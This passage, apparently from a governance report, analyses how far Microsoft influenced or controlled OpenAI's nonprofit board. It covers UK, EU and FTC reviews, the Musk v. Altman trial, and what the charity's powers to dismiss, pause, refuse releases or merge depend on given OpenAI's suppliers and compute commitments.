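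Microsoft's 27% shareholding after October 2025 would not automatically have reopened the case. Microsoft already had material influence, so the authority would have needed evidence that the new terms let Microsoft determine OpenAI's policy. But OpenAI's charity had kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

### How the companies' accounts changed

Microsoft and OpenAI did not tell the authority the same story, and OpenAI's changed considerably during the inquiry.

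| Date | Company | What it told the authority |
|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2023 | OpenAI | Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control |
| 7 May 2024 | Microsoft | It had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019, but had never gained control |
| 8 July 2024 | Microsoft | OpenAI's partnership with Apple and other decisions showed its independence |
| 23 September 2024 | OpenAI | Microsoft had some form of hold over five "critical inputs" |
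| 17 October 2024 | OpenAI | Microsoft had an incentive to use its leverage over OpenAI's restructuring |
| 13 January 2025 | Microsoft | It was no longer OpenAI's exclusive compute supplier "in practice" |

Microsoft's concession in May 2024 that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 helped its case. Influence that old could not be reviewed, so the authority had to show control, which is much harder to establish than material influence. If Microsoft had denied having any influence before November 2023, the authority might have treated that month's events as the point at which Microsoft first acquired it. Microsoft also gave up little by making the concession, because it matched what the authority already believed.

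OpenAI's denial therefore carried a risk for both companies. If the authority had believed that Microsoft had no material influence in 2019, it could have treated any influence it found later as new and reviewed it.

OpenAI had reasons to deny that Microsoft could sway it. In December 2023 its board was three weeks old, and a merger investigation could have disrupted a partnership that OpenAI relied on for money and servers. Admitting to an investor's influence would also have been awkward for a charity that had promised to put its mission first. OpenAI told the authority that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide resources between research and training, safety work and commercial products. This could be true even if Microsoft strongly influenced how many resources OpenAI had.

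By September 2024 OpenAI wanted more compute than Microsoft was supplying and was preparing a restructuring that needed Microsoft's consent. The authority redacted the names of the five inputs and OpenAI's description of Microsoft's position over them. The five very likely include compute and money, since the authority treated both as essential to an AI developer. The authority also noted that two of OpenAI's points were true "at the time of the submission", which suggests the terms had changed by the time of the decision.

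OpenAI wrote that it wanted to keep "honouring and protecting" the commercial bargain Microsoft had struck when it first invested, and it did not ask the authority to end the partnership. OpenAI would probably have benefited most from regulatory pressure that made Microsoft more flexible without blocking future investment. The January 2025 agreement gave OpenAI much of what such pressure could have achieved, though the companies had other reasons to sign it.

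Microsoft and OpenAI had disagreed about whether Microsoft had influence over OpenAI, but by the autumn of 2024 both had told a regulator that Microsoft could affect OpenAI's policy. Each company's account suited its interests at the time, so neither is a reliable guide to how far that influence went.

### The European Commission's narrower question

The European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition rules, announced in January 2024 that it was checking whether it could review Microsoft's investment as a merger (European Commission, 2024). EU merger law has no equivalent of material influence. A Commission spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that officials would have to find "a change of control on a lasting basis" before they could examine any effect on competition.

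Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said on 28 June 2024 that the European Commission was closing its merger review after concluding that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. In the speech, republished by IEU Monitoring (2024), she listed the events that had prompted the review, including the January 2023 investment, Altman's dismissal and return, and Microsoft's observer seat. She warned that partnerships must not become "a disguise for one partner getting a controlling influence over the other".

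Vestager did not explain the evidence behind this conclusion. The UK's later findings are consistent with it, because even a high degree of material influence would fall short of the EU's threshold. The UK findings are also much more detailed, so the EU result adds little to them.

She added that "the story is not over". Under separate rules against anti-competitive conduct, which do not depend on a change of control, the Commission was sending further questions about exclusivity clauses in Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI. It also planned to question competitors about OpenAI's exclusive use of Azure, according to Fortune's *EU to grill Microsoft rivals about OpenAI investment* (2024). The Commission was requesting information and had not made a formal accusation. Over the next two years, Microsoft and OpenAI dropped most of the exclusivity it had been asking about.

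In a speech that September, also republished by IEU Monitoring (2024), Vestager said that investing in an AI developer did not merit merger review as long as the developer stayed independent and could enter other partnerships. OpenAI was a difficult case by this standard because it could work with Apple but could not buy compute from Amazon or Google without Microsoft's permission.

### The FTC's staff report

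In January 2024, the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and the AI developer Anthropic to provide information for research, not to bring a case. A year later, FTC staff reported that the partnerships gave cloud companies "certain consultation, control, and exclusivity rights", to varying degrees.

The staff did not find that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. They used "control" loosely, mainly when discussing board seats, and stated that their report was not a formal legal or economic analysis. They also anonymized many of the details to protect trade secrets. At least one cloud company received advance notice of important decisions by its AI partner, and at least one partnership required the developer to offer new models on its partner's cloud no later than on its own API. The cloud company in each case could have been Microsoft, Amazon or Google.

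The anonymous documents are more useful as evidence of how cloud companies thought about these deals. One company described its partnerships as a "bridge" until its own models were competitive. Another expected to recover the cost of data centres built for its AI partner even if the partner ran out of money, because it could rent the machines to others or use them itself. If Microsoft was in a similar position, it had less to lose from a break with OpenAI than its spending on data centres suggests.

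The commissioners voted to release the report on 17 January 2025, three days before President Trump took office. Two of them disagreed with part of it (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). Ferguson became the agency's chairman days later. In August, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke wrote that the report's significance under the new administration was still uncertain (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025).

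### Musk's claim against Microsoft

The California case came closest to addressing whether Microsoft had helped divert the charity from its purpose. Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million, argued that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached their duties to him by turning a charity into a closed, profit-seeking business, and that Microsoft had aided and abetted them.

Under California law, Musk had to prove that Microsoft knew the others were breaching a duty and that it gave them substantial help. Microsoft disputed only that it knew of a breach when it asked the judge to dismiss the claim before trial. A vague suspicion does not count as knowledge, but a plaintiff can rely on circumstantial evidence that the defendant must have known.

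On 15 January 2026, in *Musk v. Altman*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claims against Microsoft for interference with a contract and unjust enrichment. She sent the aiding claim to trial, relying mainly on three pieces of evidence.

The earliest evidence was a March 2018 email from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, about a plan Altman had shared for a commercial venture selling AI training hardware and services. Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plan. He could not imagine that they had funded an open research effort so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". The email shows that a senior Microsoft executive saw the conflict between open research and a closed, for-profit business 16 months before Microsoft invested. But Scott was guessing at what donors believed, and Microsoft later funded a different plan.

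The second was the October 2020 notes containing the "effectively owning" remark. They also record Nadella's comment, made a month after Musk publicly complained about the partnership, that Microsoft needed to think through Musk's perspective on "closed openai". The notes are good evidence that Microsoft knew Musk objected, but his objection doesn't show that he had a legal right to stop the deal.

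The last document was Altman's February 2022 restructuring plan, which proposed removing the nonprofit from formal control "to mitigate private benefit risk". US tax law forbids a charity to serve private interests more than incidentally, and a charity running a company that could make its investors rich might appear to do so. Of these documents, the plan bears most directly on the board's power, because it shows that Microsoft knew Altman wanted to end the nonprofit's formal control 21 months before the board dismissed him. But the proposal came from OpenAI, and the judge cited no evidence that Microsoft had asked for it.

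Microsoft answered that nobody had told it of any special duties to Musk. OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption disclosed no agreement with him. OpenAI also assured Microsoft in their 2019, 2021 and 2023 contracts that the partnership would not breach its obligations to anyone else. At the trial, Nadella testified that Musk had never complained to him that the investments broke any commitment.

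The judge thought this evidence contradicted Musk's account but did not settle the matter. At that stage she had to read the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk, so her ruling meant only that a reasonable jury could have agreed with him.

Even a victory for Musk would not have established that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, because a company can help someone breach a duty by giving them money without having any say over what they do next. A defeat on the merits would not have shown that the board was independent either, since Microsoft could have had a great deal of leverage and still known nothing about promises to a donor.

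### A verdict on timing

The jury decided on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. The verdict form shows that jurors answered only the questions about time limits, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), so they did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had breached a duty or whether Microsoft had knowingly helped. Gonzalez Rogers upheld the verdict and said substantial evidence supported it.

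Musk filed the suit in August 2024. The time limit for fraud is three years, so his fraud claim was too late if he had discovered the alleged deception, or should have, before August 2021. He said he learned its true extent only in 2023, after Microsoft's $10 billion investment. But OpenAI had sent him an outline of the for-profit subsidiary's terms in 2018, and his public complaints in September 2020 also cast doubt on his account. The verdict form does not show which evidence persuaded the jurors.

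Nobody had ruled on the merits, and Musk called the result "a calendar technicality". But his delay in suing mattered, because Microsoft committed another $12 billion to OpenAI between his 2020 complaints and the lawsuit. Time limits exist partly so that people can make such commitments without fear of old claims.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). Appeals there commonly take more than a year. If he won, the court would most likely order another trial rather than rule that Microsoft had done anything wrong.

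The appeal may also have to wait for the rest of the lawsuit, because the losing side in federal court can usually appeal only when the whole case is over, unless the judge enters a separate judgment on part of it. In January 2026, nine claims by Musk and his co-plaintiffs were still set aside for a second phase. These claims include antitrust claims about exclusive dealing and acquisitions, which could lead a court to examine Microsoft's contracts more directly than the first trial did.

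### Why nobody examined the charity's mission

None of these bodies asked whether OpenAI's board could still carry out the charity's mission. The competition authorities' job was to protect competition, which can conflict with what a cautious board wants. If the directors held back a powerful model because they thought it unsafe, competitors and customers would have less choice. If the UK authority had found that Microsoft controlled OpenAI and was harming competition, one possible remedy would have been to give more companies access to OpenAI's models.

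The UK threshold was also too high to cover a problem that a charity's board might face. Suppose Microsoft's likely reaction deterred the directors from one safety decision in five. Microsoft would not be determining OpenAI's policy, because the board would still make the other four decisions freely, but the board would have failed in its main duty if the fifth concerned the most dangerous model. The authority recorded OpenAI's claim that it alone decided how much to spend on safety work, but made no finding on whether Microsoft's pressure affected that spending.

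The California court considered the charity's purpose because Musk, a donor, said he had given money on condition that OpenAI stay open source and remain a nonprofit. A jury could have found that OpenAI broke both promises without learning whether its directors could stop a product that Microsoft wanted. The judge also ruled that the risk of human extinction from AI was outside the scope of the trial, although it was one of the founders' reasons for creating the charity.

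The attorneys general of Delaware and California were better placed to examine whether Microsoft influenced or controlled OpenAI's nonprofit board, but the terms they negotiated in October 2025 bind OpenAI, not Microsoft.

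## What the charity's powers are worth when it depends on a supplier

OpenAI's charity can use most of its legal powers just by voting, but what happens next depends on staff, chips, money and technology. In November 2023, Microsoft supplied or could attract most of these. Ownership was more spread out by late 2026, but little of it had passed to the charity.

### Five powers and what they require

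| Power | What it takes besides a vote | Who had this in November 2023 | Who has it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the chief executive | Employees willing to work for a successor | The employees, whom Microsoft had offered to hire | The employees, who can still leave but have more to lose |
| Refuse a release | Control over every copy of the model | OpenAI and Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft and any newer licensees |
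| Pause training | Money for idle machines, and researchers who will wait | Microsoft owned the machines and still owed OpenAI much of its funding | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others own the machines; customers and investors provide the money |
| Change supplier | Spare chips elsewhere, and permission to use them | Microsoft, whose consent OpenAI needed | OpenAI's management, within the purchases it has already promised |
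| Merge or wind up the company | Investors' consent, and a safe home for the staff and technology | Probably Microsoft, which had nearly all the investors' votes | The charity can block a merger, but needs other parties to complete one |

Four votes were enough to dismiss Altman, but keeping him out would have required several hundred employees willing to work for Shear. The charity now appoints the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, who choose the chief executive. However, a rival would find it much harder to pay for a mass move today. Microsoft's 2023 estimate of $25 billion for such a move was 29% of the $86 billion at which investors then valued OpenAI. The same percentage of the November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion would be about $363 billion, more than Microsoft's revenue in the year to June 2026. New investors have diluted the employees' stakes since 2023, but even a third of that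 sum would be $121 billion. Employees could still leave in small groups, as Sutskever and Murati did to found their own AI companies. They also now have more reason to oppose a dismissal that might lower the share price.

Refusing to release a model works only if nobody else can release it. The charity's Safety and Security Committee has a clearer power to stop OpenAI than the directors had in 2023, but that power does not cover Microsoft or any other licensee. To stop a licensee, the committee would need a licence term that lets OpenAI recall a model, and the companies have not published one.

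OpenAI's bills would continue during a pause in training, which otherwise looks like the simplest of the five decisions because it only requires people to stop work. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and in 2025 about half its compute went to research and training. If that proportion still holds, a three-month pause would leave OpenAI paying for about $6 billion of computing power it couldn't use as planned, though it could recover some of this by using the machines to serve customers. Researchers are harder to keep, because many would tolerate a pause of a few weeks but might leave during one that lasted a year, and Microsoft was ready to hire them in November 2023.

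OpenAI's freedom to change supplier has grown the most. In 2023 it could not leave Azure without Microsoft's consent, and now it can buy computing power from anyone. But management negotiates the contracts for computing power, and they are not on California's list of decisions that need the charity's written approval. If the charity wanted a different supplier, it would have to persuade the company's directors or replace them.

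### Closing or merging the company

The New York Times reported in November 2023 that OpenAI executives had warned the directors that the company might collapse. Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission.

This is a defensible reading of the charity's duty. *Not for Private Gain* makes the related point that OpenAI is trying to build AGI but "building AGI is not its mission". If the directors had concluded that their company made AGI less likely to benefit humanity, they might have had a duty to close it.

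Closing the company would not have ended its work. Microsoft would probably have kept its licence and machines, and it had promised jobs to OpenAI's staff. Even in a bankruptcy, US law generally lets a licensee keep using the technology when the bankrupt owner tries to drop the contract. This greatly weakened Toner's argument, because by Monday OpenAI's technology and research team seemed more likely to end up at Microsoft, where the charity would have had no say, than to disappear with the company.

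A merger might have kept the team under directors who shared the charity's aims. OpenAI's Charter commits it to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. During the weekend after the dismissal, the board discussed a merger with Anthropic, an AI developer founded by former OpenAI employees. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he disliked the idea, that the other directors were more supportive, and that the talks ended because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised.

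Microsoft might have been another obstacle to a merger with Anthropic. Its consent was probably necessary, and OpenAI's exclusive contract with Azure would have been hard to reconcile with Anthropic's arrangements with Amazon and Google. Since October 2025 a merger has needed the charity's written approval, so the charity can block one, but it would need company directors willing to propose it, a willing partner and probably a shareholder vote to bring one about.

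### Stopping and steering

A board can block a decision by withholding its consent, but it needs people and resources to carry out an alternative. OpenAI's charity has good legal tools for stopping a release, a merger or a change of mission, and few resources for running the business differently afterwards. In November 2023 the directors stopped Altman from running OpenAI for four days, but they could not direct the company under Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, without the staff.

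The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's had the same problem, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026). When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought the business in 2000, it agreed to a special board whose independent directors chose their own successors. They could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission, but Unilever controlled operations and finance.

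In July 2021 these directors decided that Ben & Jerry's should not renew its agreement with its Israeli licensee, and announced this over Unilever's objections. States sold Unilever's securities, an activist investor intervened and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022, before the agreement had run out, Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. This made the directors' refusal to renew pointless, even though they had the right to refuse.

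Fried and Reiter regard OpenAI as a second case of the same failure. The usual criticism of directors who are supposed to put a mission before profit is that they will do too little, because they need investors, business partners and staff. Fried and Reiter accept that risk but argue that such directors may also do too much, both harming investors and defeating their own mission. They point out that OpenAI's directors nearly destroyed the company, Altman returned, and the researchers who seemed most concerned about safety later left for ventures that could compete with it.

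Two companies are not much evidence, and Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. It is also hard to know whether those researchers would have stayed if the board had never acted. But the directors' dependence on others may explain both failures that Fried and Reiter discuss. A board that can stop the business but not direct it may give in to avoid a crisis, or may act and cause one that it cannot manage.

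If OpenAI's directors refuse to release a model, competitors can weaken the effect of that refusal even if every copy stays inside OpenAI. Fried and Reiter expect companies without such directors to "rush to seize profitable opportunities" that OpenAI gives up. How much a refusal achieves then depends on OpenAI's lead. If its nearest rival is six months behind, refusing to release a model only delays that capability by about six months. The delay could still be valuable if researchers use it to find a dangerous flaw.

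Toner and McCauley wrote in a May 2024 article in The Economist that AI companies' self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and that governments should start building effective rules. The Competition and Markets Authority cites the article as an account of why they dismissed Altman. Even if they had handled the dismissal better, they could not have bound Microsoft. A rule that applied to Microsoft and every other developer would stop a dangerous product from moving to another company.

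### OpenAI's independent acts

OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft had limits. Some of the Competition and Markets Authority's examples of OpenAI's independence, including ChatGPT Enterprise and features for Google Drive, came from Microsoft's submissions. Microsoft was trying to show that it did not control OpenAI, so it naturally chose favourable examples. Still, nobody disputes that OpenAI launched these products.

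The new investors are better evidence. Thrive Capital put more than $1 billion into the October 2024 funding round, and the authority concluded that the round and the banks' credit facility had reduced OpenAI's financial dependence on Microsoft.

All of these decisions helped OpenAI sell more or raise more money, so its managers would have wanted them under almost any board. They show that OpenAI could compete with Microsoft, but they are weak evidence that the charity could make a decision that cost both companies revenue. The board's clearest attempt at such a decision was its dismissal of Altman, which it reversed.

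The board has become less dependent on OpenAI's executives. It grew from four members in December 2023 to ten by January 2025, and Altman was the only executive among the ten. The nine independent directors no longer needed an executive's vote to dismiss him.

### How much Microsoft would lose

Microsoft now depends on OpenAI much more than it did in 2023. The table compares Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI with its total revenue and Azure's. The OpenAI figures come from Microsoft's annual report and the quarterly filing that Bishop cited. The total and Azure figures come from Microsoft's July earnings call and from Bishop (2026), *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*.

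| | Year to June 2026 | Quarter to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from OpenAI | $24.1 billion | $10 billion |
| Microsoft's total revenue | $331 billion | $92.3 billion |
| OpenAI's share of the total | 7% | 11% |
| Azure's revenue | Just over $100 billion | $33.2 billion |
| OpenAI's share of Azure's revenue, if all its payments were for Azure | 24% | 30% |

The last row is an upper limit because some of the money is revenue share. OpenAI matters even more to Microsoft's AI business, where it accounts for about 70% of revenue, according to an estimate drawn from Microsoft's filings and reported by Corden (2026) in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*.

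Money now flows mostly from OpenAI to Microsoft. By June 2026 Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had promised since 2019, and it then earned $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in a single quarter. The remaining $1.1 billion would cover about eight days of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026, so withholding it would no longer be much of a threat. At the end of June, OpenAI owed Microsoft roughly three months' worth of bills at that year's average rate.

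Microsoft also held an interest of about 25% in OpenAI at that date. It treats OpenAI as a related party in its accounts and uses the equity method, which companies generally apply when they have significant influence over a business but do not control it. This fits the UK regulator's conclusion, although accountants and competition authorities apply different tests.

Orders on this scale make Microsoft less likely to cut OpenAI off, but they also give it a stronger reason to oppose a slowdown. In November 2023, a pause in training would mainly have threatened the future value of Microsoft's investment and products. In late 2026, it could reduce Microsoft's cloud sales within months. OpenAI's managers can bargain for better prices or faster delivery because Microsoft wants their orders. The charity would have much less to bargain with if it wanted OpenAI to order less.

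### Whether more suppliers help the charity

Having several suppliers protects both the charity and OpenAI's management against retaliation by any one supplier. If the charity's committee blocked a model that Microsoft wanted to sell, and Microsoft responded by delaying new data centres, OpenAI could now order capacity from Oracle or Amazon instead. The committee therefore has less reason to fear Microsoft's reaction.

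A board that wanted OpenAI to grow more slowly would first have to renegotiate its long-term purchase commitments. OpenAI had signed compute contracts worth about $730 billion by November 2026. If it spread them over seven years, the length of its 2025 Amazon contract, it would pay about $104 billion a year, twice the $50 billion it planned to spend on compute in 2026. If it kept spending $50 billion a year, it would pay only $350 billion over those seven years, leaving about $380 billion unpaid. OpenAI can pay the full amount only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep providing money.

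Renegotiating with many suppliers may also be harder than renegotiating with one. If five suppliers each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing to postpone deliveries, there would be about a 33% chance that all five would agree. Amazon is also a shareholder in OpenAI, and SoftBank is an investor that owns the company leasing OpenAI a data-centre campus, so slower growth would reduce both the value of their investments and their income from supplying OpenAI.

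The contracts may be easier for OpenAI to leave than their total value suggests. While chips are scarce, a supplier might accept a modest payment for releasing OpenAI, because it could rent the capacity to someone else. It would be much less willing to accept such a deal if demand for AI fell, which is also when OpenAI would most need one.

Having more suppliers therefore helps the charity refuse a demand from Microsoft, but does little to help it slow the business down. The charity could improve its position by asking the company to seek supply contracts that let it postpone purchases whenever the Safety and Security Committee stops a model. No published contract summary mentions such a right. Suppliers competing for OpenAI's business might agree to it at a price, but management would have to ask, and managers who want the company to grow have little reason to.

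### Other charities that control businesses

All charities rely on somebody. A university needs tuition and government grants, and a hospital needs insurers' payments, yet their trustees remain in control. On this view, OpenAI's directors made their own decision in November 2023. They could have kept Shear and accepted the losses, but they judged that taking Altman back would serve the mission better. Yielding to circumstances is part of any board's job, and a charity that ignored its funders would soon have no money for its mission.

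This argument is right about the law and a useful warning against treating every compromise as capture. But a university's funder can usually only stop paying. Microsoft could have withdrawn its support and then continued the charity's work for profit, with most of the same researchers and a licence to the same technology. The directors had to consider how OpenAI would manage if its staff left, and also what Microsoft would do with them.

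OpenAI has both outside investors and a mission that could require it to give up a great deal of profit. Foundations control other very large companies, such as the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk and the American chocolate company Hershey, but Fried and Reiter argue that neither is a close parallel because their owners' missions largely match investors' interests. The engineering company Bosch and the clothing company Patagonia have owners with a mission but no outside investors.

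Anthropic also has people who guard its mission, but a large enough majority of its shareholders can remove them. OpenAI's investors have no such power over the charity. Fried and Reiter think this makes OpenAI riskier for investors. It is an advantage for the charity, but only against shareholders, because suppliers and employees can leave without a vote.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation also has a fully independent board, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the 130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. Critics told the newspaper they could not see how essentially the same people could both pursue OpenAI's charitable mission and maximise profits for its business. Separate directors would not give the charity more chips or researchers, but they could consider a pause without also being responsible for the company's contracts.

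*The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, by the nonprofit law specialists Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, puts more weight on outside enforcement. It warns that the business could subordinate the charity's purpose to profit if OpenAI does not follow the rules for charities, and it argues that a government authority should remain alert. The directors would have a reason to resist management because an attorney general could go to court if they neglected their duty. But a court order would not persuade researchers to stay or reduce what OpenAI owed its suppliers.

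The charity now has a large resource it lacked in 2023, ordinary shares that were worth about $290 billion in late 2026. Its power to appoint the company's directors comes from separate Class N shares, so it could probably sell some ordinary shares without losing control. The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that the charity does not have to pay out 5% of its assets each year, because it is legally a public charity rather than a private foundation. Selling 5% of its shares in a year would raise about $14.5 billion. That could pay twice over for the computing power left idle by a three-month pause, or fund bonuses for researchers who stayed through the pause.

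The shares would lose value just when the charity needed the money, because buyers would pay less for a company that had stopped training new models. Even after a 40% fall, they would be worth about $174 billion. Until OpenAI lists its shares, the charity would also have to find buyers, which would be easier if it sold some well before any dispute.
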